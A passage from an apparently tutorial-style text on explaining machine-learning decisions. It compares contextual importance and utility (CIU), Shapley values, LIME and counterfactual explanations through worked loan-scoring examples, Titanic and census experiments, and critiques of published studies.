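Suppose a lender's model computes a score *f* = 0.4*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.2*x*₃ + 0.1*x*₄ from an applicant's payment record, income, savings and years in her job, all rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Her values are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and the average of each feature is 0.5. Her score is 0.62 and the reference level is 0.50. In a linear model the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is the weight times the distance from the average, as with the student's grades:

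- payment record: 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16
- income: 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0
- savings: 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0
- years in her job: 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.04

These add up to 0.12, which is exactly 0.62 − 0.50. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives the reference level as the model's constant term, which is 0 here. The total would then be 0.12 instead of 0.62, so this must be a slip.)

The order does matter for the lender who refuses anyone with a recent default or very high debts. Suppose 10% of applicants have a recent default and 20% have very high debts, independently of each other, so the lender approves 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. For an applicant with both problems, whichever is revealed first lowers the chance from 72% to 0, and the second changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets an influence of −36 points. This gives him a reason for the refusal, which CIU doesn't when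 it tests the features one at a time. But he could easily conclude that clearing his debts would get him halfway to approval, when the lender would still refuse him because of the default.

### The axioms

The main argument for Shapley values is that no other way of dividing the difference meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the influences add up to the whole difference between the output and the reference level.
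- Symmetry: two features that always make the same contribution get the same influence.
- Dummy: a feature that never contributes anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its influences are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee start from different conditions. They call efficiency "local accuracy", and their most important addition is consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, the influence assigned to that feature must not fall. They conclude that every additive method not based on Shapley values, including LIME, violates local accuracy, consistency or both. They also argue that symmetry is unnecessary in their setting. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that the solution is unique under a set of conditions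 that includes restricted versions of both symmetry and consistency.

Efficiency is useful to an applicant because if a lender drops an awkward feature from the list, the remaining numbers no longer add up to 0.12. A correct total doesn't prove that the individual numbers are right, though, since many wrong lists would have the same total.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

The axioms say how to divide the difference once *v*(*S*) is given for every set of features. They don't say how to find it. Most models can't run with the income left blank, so the explainer has to fill in something. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues classify the common choices:

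| Version | What replaces an absent feature | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One chosen value, such as zero or the average | The choice strongly affects the result |
| Uniform | Any value in the range, all equally likely | Rare values count as much as common ones |
| Marginal | Values taken together from one person in the data | They may not fit the applicant's known features |
| Joint-marginal | A value for each feature, drawn separately | They may not fit each other either |
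| Conditional | Values found among people who share the known features | Hard to estimate with many features |
| Search counterfactual | Values from altered cases that get a target output | Slow to compute, and the results vary a lot |
| Filtered conditional | Values from people with a chosen output, such as approval | The explanation becomes a comparison with those people |

Lundberg and Lee define their version, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), by drawing values for the absent features conditional on the known ones. But Kumar and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee's general algorithm draws these values independently of the known features. The software therefore departs from the definition when features are correlated.

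### Kernel and tree estimators

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every possible subset of the features. With 20 features, and values from 100 people to fill in the absent ones, that takes over 100 million runs for one applicant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works for every model.

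Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP tries only a sample of the sets. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear surrogate to the model's outputs, but it doesn't sort values into groups and it uses different weights. A set of *s* features out of *n* gets the weight (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)], where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three get a weight of 1/4 and sets of two get 1/8. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the reference level and the model's output exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. Nobody has to choose a width, but the results still vary somewhat because the sets are sampled at random.

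Tree SHAP is a faster method for random forests and similar models. It calculates the expected outputs from the trees themselves, using the number of training cases that ended up in each branch. Because of the additivity axiom, it can treat each tree separately and add up the results. But it requires access to the trees, so it isn't model-agnostic.

### Choosing whom to compare with

The usual reference level is the average output. Kumar and colleagues object that this may be a poor contrast, because the average may not be an outcome anyone expects or could even get. For the lender who approves 72% of applicants, the average is 0.72, but each applicant is either approved or rejected.

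The obvious reply is to choose a better reference, an approach that Kumar and colleagues credit to Merrick and Taly. An applicant who asks why she was not approved probably wants a comparison with people who were. Suppose the approved applicants average 0.9 for payment record, 0.8 for income, 0.6 for savings and 0.5 for years in the job:

| | Her value | Influence compared with all applicants | Influence compared with approved applicants |
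|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0.9 | +0.16 | 0 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Years in job | 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Reference level | | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Her score | | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Income is absent from the first comparison but is the main reason in the second. Both are correct, and the second is much more useful to her, but a lender who wanted to avoid talking about income could choose the first.

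An explanation should therefore name the group it uses for comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method relies on assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the features identically. Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods answer different questions, but it becomes a problem when the reader doesn't know which question the explanation answers.

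### When the model doesn't add things up

Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom, without which Shapley values would no longer be the only solution. They quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. They think it suits models that add up separate effects but not other models.

Their example is a model that multiplies its features, each of which averages 0 and is independent of the rest. If there are two features, with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1. Knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 0, so each gets an influence of 0.5. This is a reasonable way to share credit, because neither feature changes the expected output without the other. But it is useless as advice, because raising the second feature by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising the first by 1 would add only 0.1.

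Even a single feature can mislead someone who wants a better result. Kumar and colleagues consider a score of 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* averages 0 across the population with a standard deviation of 1. A person with *x* = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, against an average of 0. Her influence is +2, and her value is above average, so she might think that raising it further would help. It would lower her score. (Her CU would be 1, which correctly indicates that no other value is better.)

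Choosing another reference doesn't solve this problem. Compared with someone the lender approved, the applicant with a recent default and very high debts gets a Shapley value of −0.5 for each, yet fixing only one of them wouldn't change the decision. A Shapley value averages a feature's effects over many combinations of the applicant's feature values and those of people in the reference group, so in general it isn't the effect of any change the applicant could make.

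Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging over so many contrasts resembles the way people explain things. They borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if they have at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. For a long-winged beetle with both mutations, compared with one that has neither and lives at the wrong temperature, the temperature gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. An explanation that showed only the largest influence would therefore also cite the temperature, which seems to weaken the objection.

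Their last objection concerns using Shapley values to judge whether a model is acceptable. They cite research in which data scientists trusted SHAP charts they did not understand, and conclude that the values don't directly answer any specific question about a model's errors or biases. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a partial answer. He trains a second model to predict a protected attribute, such as gender, from people's Shapley values alone. If it predicts better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently. This test can reveal unequal treatment even when a model approves both sexes equally often, because it penalises women on one feature and favours them on another. Shapley values suit the test because they are signed and cover every feature, but an auditor needs them for many people.

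### Proofs of what Shapley values can't do

Several results from 2025 and 2026 show that some of these problems remain even with exact computation. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describe models in which the only feature that matters for a prediction gets a Shapley value of 0. A small example shows how this happens. A model has two yes-or-no features, and all four combinations are equally common:

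| | Second feature is 0 | Second feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature is 0 | 4 | 0 |
| First feature is 1 | 1 | 1 |

A person with a 1 for both features has an output of 1. Changing the first feature would lower the output to 0, while changing the second would make no difference. The average output is 1.5. Revealing the first feature lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1 if it is revealed first, and raises it from 0.5 to 1 if it is revealed second. These changes cancel out, so the first feature's Shapley value is 0, while the second feature's is −0.5. This happens because people who differ from this person on both features have an output of 4.

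Such models are easy to construct, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* states that there are arbitrarily many. It is less clear how often models in real use behave this badly.

Amoukou and Brunel describe a more ordinary case, where a model uses different formulas for different people. Suppose a lender scores employees by their income and the self-employed by their savings. Half of the applicants are employees, income and savings both average 0.5, and all the features are independent. An employee with an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.9 gets a score of 0.5, which is the average. Her Shapley values are 0 for income, +0.1 for savings and −0.1 for being an employee, although the lender never used her savings. This makes some sense, because her savings would have helped her if she had been self-employed. But she would be wrong to think that they helped her as an employee,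 and changing them would not change her score.

Amoukou and Brunel prove that this can happen with any model made of linear pieces, a class that includes many neural networks, and they find the same fault in LIME. They propose grouping people for whom the same features matter and measuring each feature's importance within each group. This works only if the groups match the model's formulas, and they give an example in which their method can't distinguish two formulas.

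*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. For example, one model may rely on annual income and another, equally accurate, on monthly income. A ranking that is faithful to both must either change from one model to the other or leave the two incomes tied. The paper proposes averaging over many models and accepting ties. This would not help a refused applicant, who needs to know about the one model that scored her. But if the lender retrains that model every month, the main reason she is given could change between March and April even though nothing about her has changed.

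## The same predictions explained by CIU, Shapley values and LIME

A lender could run all three methods on the same refusal and get three different explanations. To make them comparable, Främling and colleagues combined CI and CU in 2021 into a measure called contextual influence. In its current form it is:

contextual influence = CI × (CU − reference)

The reference is usually 0.5, the middle of the utility scale. The applicant whose income had a CI of 0.5 and a CU of 0.3 gets 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.10 for income. This means her 45% chance of approval is 10 points below 55%, the midpoint of the 30% to 80% range she could reach by changing only her income. The loan's length gets 0 because 45% is the midpoint of its range.

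For a linear model, contextual influence can equal the Shapley value. The linear score in the previous section has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the applicant's contextual influences are 0.16, 0, 0 and −0.04, the same as her Shapley values. They match because every feature's average is in the middle of its range. If the average payment record were 0.8, her record's Shapley value would fall from 0.16 to 0.04, but its contextual influence would stay at 0.16.

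An explainer can change the reference. In his Python example, Främling sets it to 0.404, the average predicted chance of survival on the Titanic, to match SHAP's reference. The match is only partial, because CU measures a position within one feature's range. In the loan example, changing the loan's length moves the output between 40% and 50%. With a reference of 0.6, CIU would therefore compare this feature with an output of 46%, whereas a Shapley explanation would start from 60% for every feature.

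Främling also argues that contextual influence is easier to judge because its scale has a fixed length of 1, whereas the size of a SHAP or LIME value is only meaningful relative to the other values. This seems a little unfair to SHAP, because when the output is a probability, a Shapley value of −0.2 is a drop of 20 percentage points, which most people can judge on its own.

### Two lamps and a staircase light

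Very small functions show where the methods differ. A room that is lit if at least one of two lamps is on follows the OR function. A staircase light with a switch at each end follows XOR, because it is on when the switches are in different positions. Främling works out CI and CU for both functions. The Shapley values below assume that all four input combinations are equally common. The last row adds a lamp with two bulbs, whose brightness is the average of the two bulbs' brightness.

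| Function and inputs | CI | CU | Contextual influence | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | undefined | 0 and 0 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| OR at (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and undefined | 0.5 and 0 | 0.375 and −0.125 |
| XOR at (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Average at (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The output is 1 in every row. With both lamps on, the room is like the applicant with both a recent default and very high debts. Each lamp's CI correctly shows that switching off that lamp alone would leave the room lit, but only the CI of the pair, which is 1, explains why the room is lit. Each lamp's Shapley value also explains the light, since either lamp alone raises the chance of light from 75% to 100%, but it doesn't show how to make the room dark.

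When only the first lamp is on, the second gets a Shapley value of −0.125, because learning that the second lamp is off makes light less likely if one doesn't yet know that the first is on. Switching the second lamp on would change nothing, so its CI of 0 is the better answer for anyone who wants to know what they could change.

For the staircase light, a CI of 1 correctly indicates that either switch alone can turn it off. You can't predict whether the light is on from one switch without knowing the position of the other, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 equally. CI distinguishes this light from the lamp with two bulbs, where switching off one bulb only halves the brightness, but the Shapley values are the same for both.

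The contextual influences for XOR add up to 1, which is twice the difference between the output and its average, and it would be a mistake to read them as shares of any quantity.

### When every influence is zero

In 2023 Främling compared the methods on two known functions and two real datasets, repeating each calculation 50 times. The simplest test used the linear function with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. He fitted a linear model to 194,481 points covering every combination of feature values in steps of 0.05, then explained the instance where all four features are 0.5.

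This instance is average in every respect, so all its influences should be zero. Contextual influence was exactly zero every time. The Shapley values and LIME's coefficients averaged between −0.003 and 0.004, but they varied so much that a feature could appear to help in one run and hurt in the next. The stretched axes of the charts also made these random values look substantial.

This is the null explanation mentioned earlier. CI is still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and CU is 0.5 for each feature, so the reader learns which features could change the output most and that each could raise or lower it.

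The null explanation is correct for an applicant who asks why her score differs from the average, because it doesn't differ. It is the wrong answer for someone who asks what mattered. CIU is better for an average applicant, while Shapley values are better for an applicant with two reasons for refusal, each sufficient on its own, at least if CIU tests features one at a time.

### Why the signs disagree

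The second known function adds four separate curves, so there are no interactions to complicate matters:

*f* = 0.7*x*₁ sin(10*x*₁) + 0.3*x*₂ sin(10*x*₂) + *x*₃² + (2*x*₄⁴ − 1.5*x*₄²)

Främling trained a model to imitate it closely and explained an instance whose output was near the average.

| Feature | CI | CU | Contextual influence | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0.63 | 0.300 | 0.416 | −0.025 | −0.031 | −0.049 |
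| *x*₂ = 0.63 | 0.128 | 0.416 | −0.011 | −0.015 | −0.021 |
| *x*₃ = 0.59 | 0.321 | 0.348 | −0.049 | +0.011 | +0.095 |
| *x*₄ = 0.81 | 0.251 | 0.202 | −0.075 | −0.040 | +0.216 |

Only the signs are comparable across the last three columns, because contextual influence is a share of the output's range (about 3.1 here), while the other two are in the output's units.

The methods disagree about *x*₃ because they use different reference levels, the average contribution and the midpoint of the range. Its curve contributes 0.59² = 0.35, which is slightly above the average of about 0.34 but well below the midpoint of 0.5, so both assessments are correct.

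LIME's result for *x*₄ is harder to defend. The curve contributes −0.12 at 0.81, which is below its average of about −0.08, yet LIME gives this feature the largest positive influence. This seems to be because LIME sorts values into four groups. The curve rises steeply near 1, so it averages 0.064 over the group from 0.75 to 1 and −0.155 over the other three groups. The difference is 0.219, almost exactly LIME's value. That value is correct for the top group as a whole, but this instance is near the bottom of the group.

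Such conflicts also occur with real data. *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults* (2025), a study of people on the Alzheimer's disease spectrum, found that LIME and SHAP mostly picked the same top ten features but agreed on the direction of influence for only about half of them. A patient could therefore learn from both methods that a test result mattered but get opposite answers about whether it was a good sign. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021) concludes that LIME and SHAP are not directly comparable because they define importance differently.

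### The boy on the Titanic

Främling's first real dataset covers 2,179 people on the Titanic. He uses it to explain the 63.6% chance of survival for the eight-year-old boy from the earlier examples.

The contextual influences that Främling prints for the boy are about twice what the formula gives. The boy's age has a CI of 0.637 and a CU of 0.899, so its influence should be 0.637 × (0.899 − 0.5) = 0.254, but Främling's table has 0.508. This is probably because the 2021 and 2022 versions of the formula included a factor of 2, which made the scale run from −1 to 1. The 2023 paper omits this factor from the formula but evidently not from the calculations for the two real datasets. The table below halves Främling's figures.

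| Feature | CI | CU | Contextual influence, halved | "Shapley value" | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age: 8 | 0.637 | 0.899 | +0.254 | +0.749 | +0.203 |
| Gender: male | 0.334 | 0 | −0.167 | −0.070 | −0.419 |
| Siblings and spouses: 0 | 0.256 | 0.992 | +0.126 | +0.011 | +0.006 |
| Parents and children: 0 | 0.244 | 0 | −0.122 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| Class: first | 0.212 | 0.698 | +0.042 | +0.116 | +0.030 |
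| Fare: 72 | 0.210 | 0.373 | −0.030 | −0.056 | +0.090 |
| Embarked: Cherbourg | 0.074 | 1 | +0.037 | +0.015 | +0.096 |

The Shapley column has a more serious problem. Shapley values must add up to the output minus the average output, and an average probability can't be negative, so their total can't exceed the output of 0.636. The values in the column add up to 0.754, so they aren't plain Shapley values on the probability scale. Främling concludes from them that Shapley values seem to overemphasise age, but that conclusion needs a correct calculation first. In the 2021 comparison, the Shapley chart for the same boy has an axis marked only up to 0.4.

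Among the smaller entries, travelling without siblings or a spouse has a CIU value of +0.126 but a Shapley value of almost zero. Most passengers had no siblings or spouse on board, so this fact hardly distinguishes the boy from the average, although by CU it is nearly the best value he could have. The same reasoning applies to travelling without parents, with the sign reversed.

Främling also averaged each feature's importance over 500 people. He compared CI with the average size of the Shapley values and with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's errors increase when one feature's values are shuffled.

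| Feature | Permutation | CI | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.244 | 0.236 | 0.479 |
| Class | 0.163 | 0.254 | 0.185 |
| Age | 0.157 | 0.227 | 0.142 |
| Fare | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.107 |

He writes that all the methods rank the features in the same order, but CI puts class above gender. This may be because CI depends on the highest and lowest outputs. Gender has only two categories, while class has several, including small groups such as restaurant staff, and each additional category is another chance to find an unusually high or low output.

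He then observes that age matters clearly more for the boy (0.637) than for people in general (0.227), but these figures are on different scales. The general CIs of all seven features add up to 1, so he must have normalised them, while the boy's add up to 1.97. Dividing by that total gives the boy's age an importance of 0.32, which is still higher than the general figure, but by much less than it first appears.

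### The high earner

The second real dataset is the census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year. Främling explains an 86.3% prediction for a 27-year-old and writes that the person's capital gains are among the best possible, which makes them the most important and influential feature.

His table contradicts this. Capital gains have a CU of only 0.218, and all three methods give them a negative influence. Their CI of 0.241 is well below that of marital status (0.520), education (0.433), age (0.384) and occupation (0.320). The text and the table may describe different people.

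Marital status is also the top feature for the whole dataset by average Shapley value, with 22.7% of the total. Främling finds this difficult to explain, but marital status also ranks first by permutation importance, and by CIU for the one person he examines. The methods differ more on capital gains, which make up only 14.0% of the Shapley total because few people have large gains. Their share by CI is more than twice that.

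These slips mean that the two real datasets can't support strong conclusions about which method describes a model better, but they don't affect the definitions of CI and CU.

### Speed and stability

CIU was faster in all four experiments. The times, in seconds, are for calculating the average importance of every feature:

| | CI | Shapley | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 713 | 27,786 | 39 |
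| Non-linear function | 618 | 35,501 | 57 |
| Titanic | 6,463 | 15,009 | 2.3 |
| Census | 3,314 | 25,111 | 7.6 |

Främling describes CI as "orders of magnitude" faster, which is somewhat exaggerated even for the non-linear function and wrong for the Titanic data. He also warns that times depend on the software as well as the method. If each total covers all 50 repetitions, as seems likely, a single Titanic explanation took about 0.3 seconds with CI and 0.6 with Shapley values. A refused applicant would not notice that difference, but an auditor who wants explanations for a million applicants would.

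CIU's numbers hardly changed from run to run, while the Shapley values changed a lot because the software Främling used estimates them from random samples. He rightly says that this variation would be a major problem for explaining credit decisions, but the definition of Shapley values involves no randomness. His linear function has only four features, so a computer can go through all 16 sets of features instead of sampling.

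Canha (2022), in *Building a Benchmark Framework for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, provides useful evidence on this point. She explained predictions of heart disease by three models and measured how much the explanations of identical patients varied:

| Model | LIME | Shapley, sampled | Kernel SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
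| Random forest | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Support vector machine | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Kernel SHAP estimates the same kind of quantity as the sampled version of Shapley values, but its results vary about a quarter as much or less. Most of the instability that Främling found therefore probably comes from the sampled version. CIU is still the most stable of the four methods, though it would also be unstable for a model with a narrow band of unusual outputs, as in the earlier example of months at an address.

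### The comparison of 2021

Främling and colleagues had already compared the three methods on data sets about irises, Boston house prices and Titanic passengers. One of the colleagues, Martin Jullum, knew Shapley values well and had published on making them more accurate. The team judged each explanation by whether its total influence was positive when the output was high and negative when it was low, and by whether it matched the model's observed behaviour.

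CIU and Shapley values gave almost identical influences for an iris and similar ones for a house. Both passed, but LIME did badly. It gave petal width a clearly positive influence on a species to which the model assigned zero probability. For a house with a predicted price of about $49,700, it ranked location on the Charles River as the most important feature, which the team calls a clear error. It also gave the local crime rate a strong negative influence, although the model's output at that rate was good. LIME had again grouped the value with others, here all crime rates above 3.677, so the cause may be the same as for *x*₄.

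In the Titanic example, the team decided that Shapley values failed the second criterion and questioned whether they met the first. The boy's chance of survival was 61%, so the team expected a mix of positive and negative influences, with the positive ones dominating, but nearly all of his Shapley values were positive. This objection is weak because Shapley values explain how far a prediction is from the average, and Främling himself later describes 61% as significantly higher than the average of 40.4%.

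The criteria also favour CIU. To check the second one, the team plotted the output against one feature at a time and called the plots the "CIU ground truth". CI and CU can be read directly off these plots, so CIU was almost certain to meet this criterion. On the first criterion, the total of the Shapley values always has the same sign as the output's difference from the average, but contextual influence has no such guarantee. With both lamps on in the OR example, the contextual influences add up to 0 even though the output is as high as possible.

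### Evidence from other groups

Nearly all the work so far comes from Främling or people working with him. Canha's benchmark rates nine methods on ten properties and favours CIU, but Främling supervised the thesis. There are few comparisons by independent groups.

*XAI for intrusion detection system* (Hariharan, Rejimol Robinson and colleagues, 2023) compares the accuracy, consistency and stability of CIU's explanations with those of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, using a model that detects attacks on computer networks.

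In *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation*, Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) used six tools, including CI and SHAP, to rank the 35 features of a model that predicts whether a neighbourhood of Belém, Brazil, will have a homicide in the following month. They left out LIME because of software conflicts. No two rankings had a correlation above 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order, so the ranking depended largely on the choice of tool.

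They also asked six public security experts to pick and rank the ten features most closely related to homicide. CI's ranking came closest to the experts' rankings, and its agreement with two of them was statistically significant. This support is weaker than it sounds, because those two experts gave almost the same ranking, and chance alone would produce about two significant results among 36 pairings of a tool with an expert. The experts were also describing crime in Belém, not the model, so agreement with them shows that a ranking is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. The paper also lists CIU as a method without local explanations, although CIU was made to explain single cases.

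*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) compared contextual influence with LIME, SHAP and two other methods on images, and found that how the explainer divides an image into regions affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. With applicants' data, an explainer makes a similar choice when deciding which features to group and which values to try.

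## Saying what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have got the applicant her loan, whereas CIU, Shapley values and LIME describe only how her features affected the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have approved her at £45,000. This could help her understand the decision, contest it (if she really earns £45,000) or get a better result next time, without needing to know how the model works.

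### The nearest input with a different outcome

Many different inputs would usually change the outcome. Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the applicant's actual features by minimising

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant, *x*′ is the altered version of her, *y*′ is the desired output and *d* is the distance between the two versions. The first term penalises outputs far from *y*′, and the second penalises large changes to *x*. The search raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to *y*′.

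Take the lender whose score is 0.4*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.2*x*₃ + 0.1*x*₄, where *x*₁ to *x*₄ are payment record, income, savings and years in the job, each between 0 and 1. Suppose it approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant with values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.39, so she is 0.11 short.

If *d* is the sum of the changes, the search raises only her payment record, which has the largest weight. With λ = 100, it raises the record by 0.244, for a score of 0.488. With λ = 1,000, it raises the record by 0.272, for a score of 0.499. The search approaches the exact answer, 0.275, but doesn't reach it. An applicant who followed the second piece of advice exactly would still fail by 0.001, so a lender should run its model on the advice before sending it.

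Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for feature *k* and the median value. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a common scale that a few millionaires hardly affect. Summing absolute changes also tends to produce sparse explanations, which change only a few features. If the formula squared the changes instead, the nearest solution for this applicant (without the scaling) would raise all four features, by 0.147, 0.110, 0.073 and 0.037.

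The scaling can decide which advice she gets. Suppose the MADs are 0.05 for payment record, 0.10 for income and 0.25 for savings. The record would have to rise by 0.275, income by 0.367 or savings by 0.55, so the scaled distances are 5.5, 3.7 and 2.2, and raising savings now counts as the smallest change. The scaling treats a feature that varies a lot between people as easy for one person to change, which is doubtful, since age also varies a lot and nobody can change theirs. The formula also fails when more than half of the people share a value, as with capital gains in the census data, because the MAD it divides by is then zero.

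Despite the paper's title, its search follows the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. An outsider who sees only the outputs doesn't have these gradients. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists alternatives, such as trying points in growing spheres around the applicant's data.

### Plausible and varied changes

The nearest input that would change the outcome may make no sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Their first counterfactuals included race values of 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactual that gave one black student an average predicted grade changed the student's race to white and raised the exam score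 from 28 to 33.5.

If a counterfactual changes a person's race, that is evidence that the network used race. The network may also have used race when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a smaller change to other inputs may have been enough to alter the outcome.

The problem is clearest with images. A change to the pixels that nobody can see can make a model mislabel a photograph, and searching for such "adversarial" changes is essentially the same as searching for a counterfactual. Later methods therefore also require the altered input to resemble real data. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) measure this resemblance by the average distance to the five nearest training instances. The method they used, which steers towards typical members of the desired class, found a valid counterfactual for only 991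 of 2,108 cases.

A single counterfactual may also depend on something the applicant can't change. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different ones, which they find by starting the search from different random points. An explainer can rule out changes to features such as age, but then there may be no counterfactual left. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compares five types of counterfactual and notes that the types that always exist may involve changing features nobody can change.

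### What CIU can say about a single change

CIU doesn't search for a counterfactual, but it can identify the features that could change the decision on their own. For the applicant with a score of 0.39, the figures are:

| | CI | CU | CI × (1 − CU) | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record: 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.275 |
| Income: 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.367 |
| Savings: 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
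| Years in job: 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.1 (only 0.2 possible) |

The first three products exceed the gap of 0.11, and those are the three features that can close it alone. This is no coincidence. When one multiplies the two formulas that Främling gives, the feature's own range cancels out:

CI × (1 − CU) = (*umax*(*i*) − *u*) / (*umax*(*I*) − *umin*(*I*))

The product is therefore the largest share of the utility's full range that changing this feature could add. It is the empty part of the bar in Främling's chart.

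The match holds for any model, linear or not, whenever the lender approves everyone at or above a fixed utility, the explainer divides the gap by the same full range, and the sampler has found the true best output. It can fail when a model picks the most probable of three or more classes, because there is then no fixed threshold. A class can win with 40% in one case and lose with 45% in another, depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

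The same test works for groups of features. For the applicant with a recent default and very high debts, the product is 0 for each feature alone and 1 for the pair, so he would have to fix both to change the outcome.

The product doesn't show the applicant how much to change. Savings has slightly more potential than income (0.16 against 0.15) but needs a much larger increase. In this linear model the increase needed is the gap divided by CI, so CI, unlike the product, ranks the features correctly. Like the chart, the product also leaves out how much money or effort a change would take and whether it is possible. Adding the amount should take little extra computation, since the sampler has already run the model on about 100 incomes and could return the lowest one that would have led to approval.

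*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) proposes a similar test, which scores each feature by the share of permitted changes to it that would lead to approval. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one. The number of loans scores 2/3, finding a guarantor scores 1, and age scores 0 because nobody can choose their age. CI × (1 − CU) would be 1 for both loans and guarantor, since it only reflects whether approval is within reach. If the applicant with 0.39 can only raise her values, her scores are 61% for payment record, 31% for savings, 27% for income and 0 for years in the job.

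Lists of important features often ignore which changes are permitted. Cheon and colleagues show an explanation of why a credit model refused one person. Changing any of the four features with the largest SHAP values was either impossible or of no use. The only two features that could have led to approval, monthly income and the number of credit lines, were not on the list. Cheon and colleagues call such lists "reasons without recourse".

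Some people have no recourse. If a model refuses everyone over 60, an older applicant can't change the outcome by saving more. Cheon and colleagues suggest that the company could withhold the explanation in such cases and notify developers or regulators. Notifying them seems right, but withholding the explanation doesn't, because an applicant in the Finnish man's position could use it to complain.

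### How changing one fact changes others

Recourse, meaning what a person could do to get a better result, differs from a counterfactual because actions have side effects. Karimi and colleagues describe someone with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000, so this person is $25,000 short. A counterfactual that changes one feature would raise the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000.

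But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. Since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, the person needs a raise of 13% rather than 33%.

Side effects can also make advice fail. Rice farmers following a counterfactual might move their paddy uphill for a better yield, but higher ground is colder, and the cold could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect any others. They propose searching for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest input, and using a causal model to work out the action's consequences. CIU has the same limitation as ordinary counterfactuals, because it holds the other features fixed.

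Wachter and colleagues knowingly ignored cause and effect. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to lay people, and that many applicants want to check their data for errors. This is a good defence when the aim is to find errors, since correcting a mistyped salary doesn't change the applicant's savings. The defence is poor when applicants want advice, because they can waste years of effort acting on a wrong assumption.

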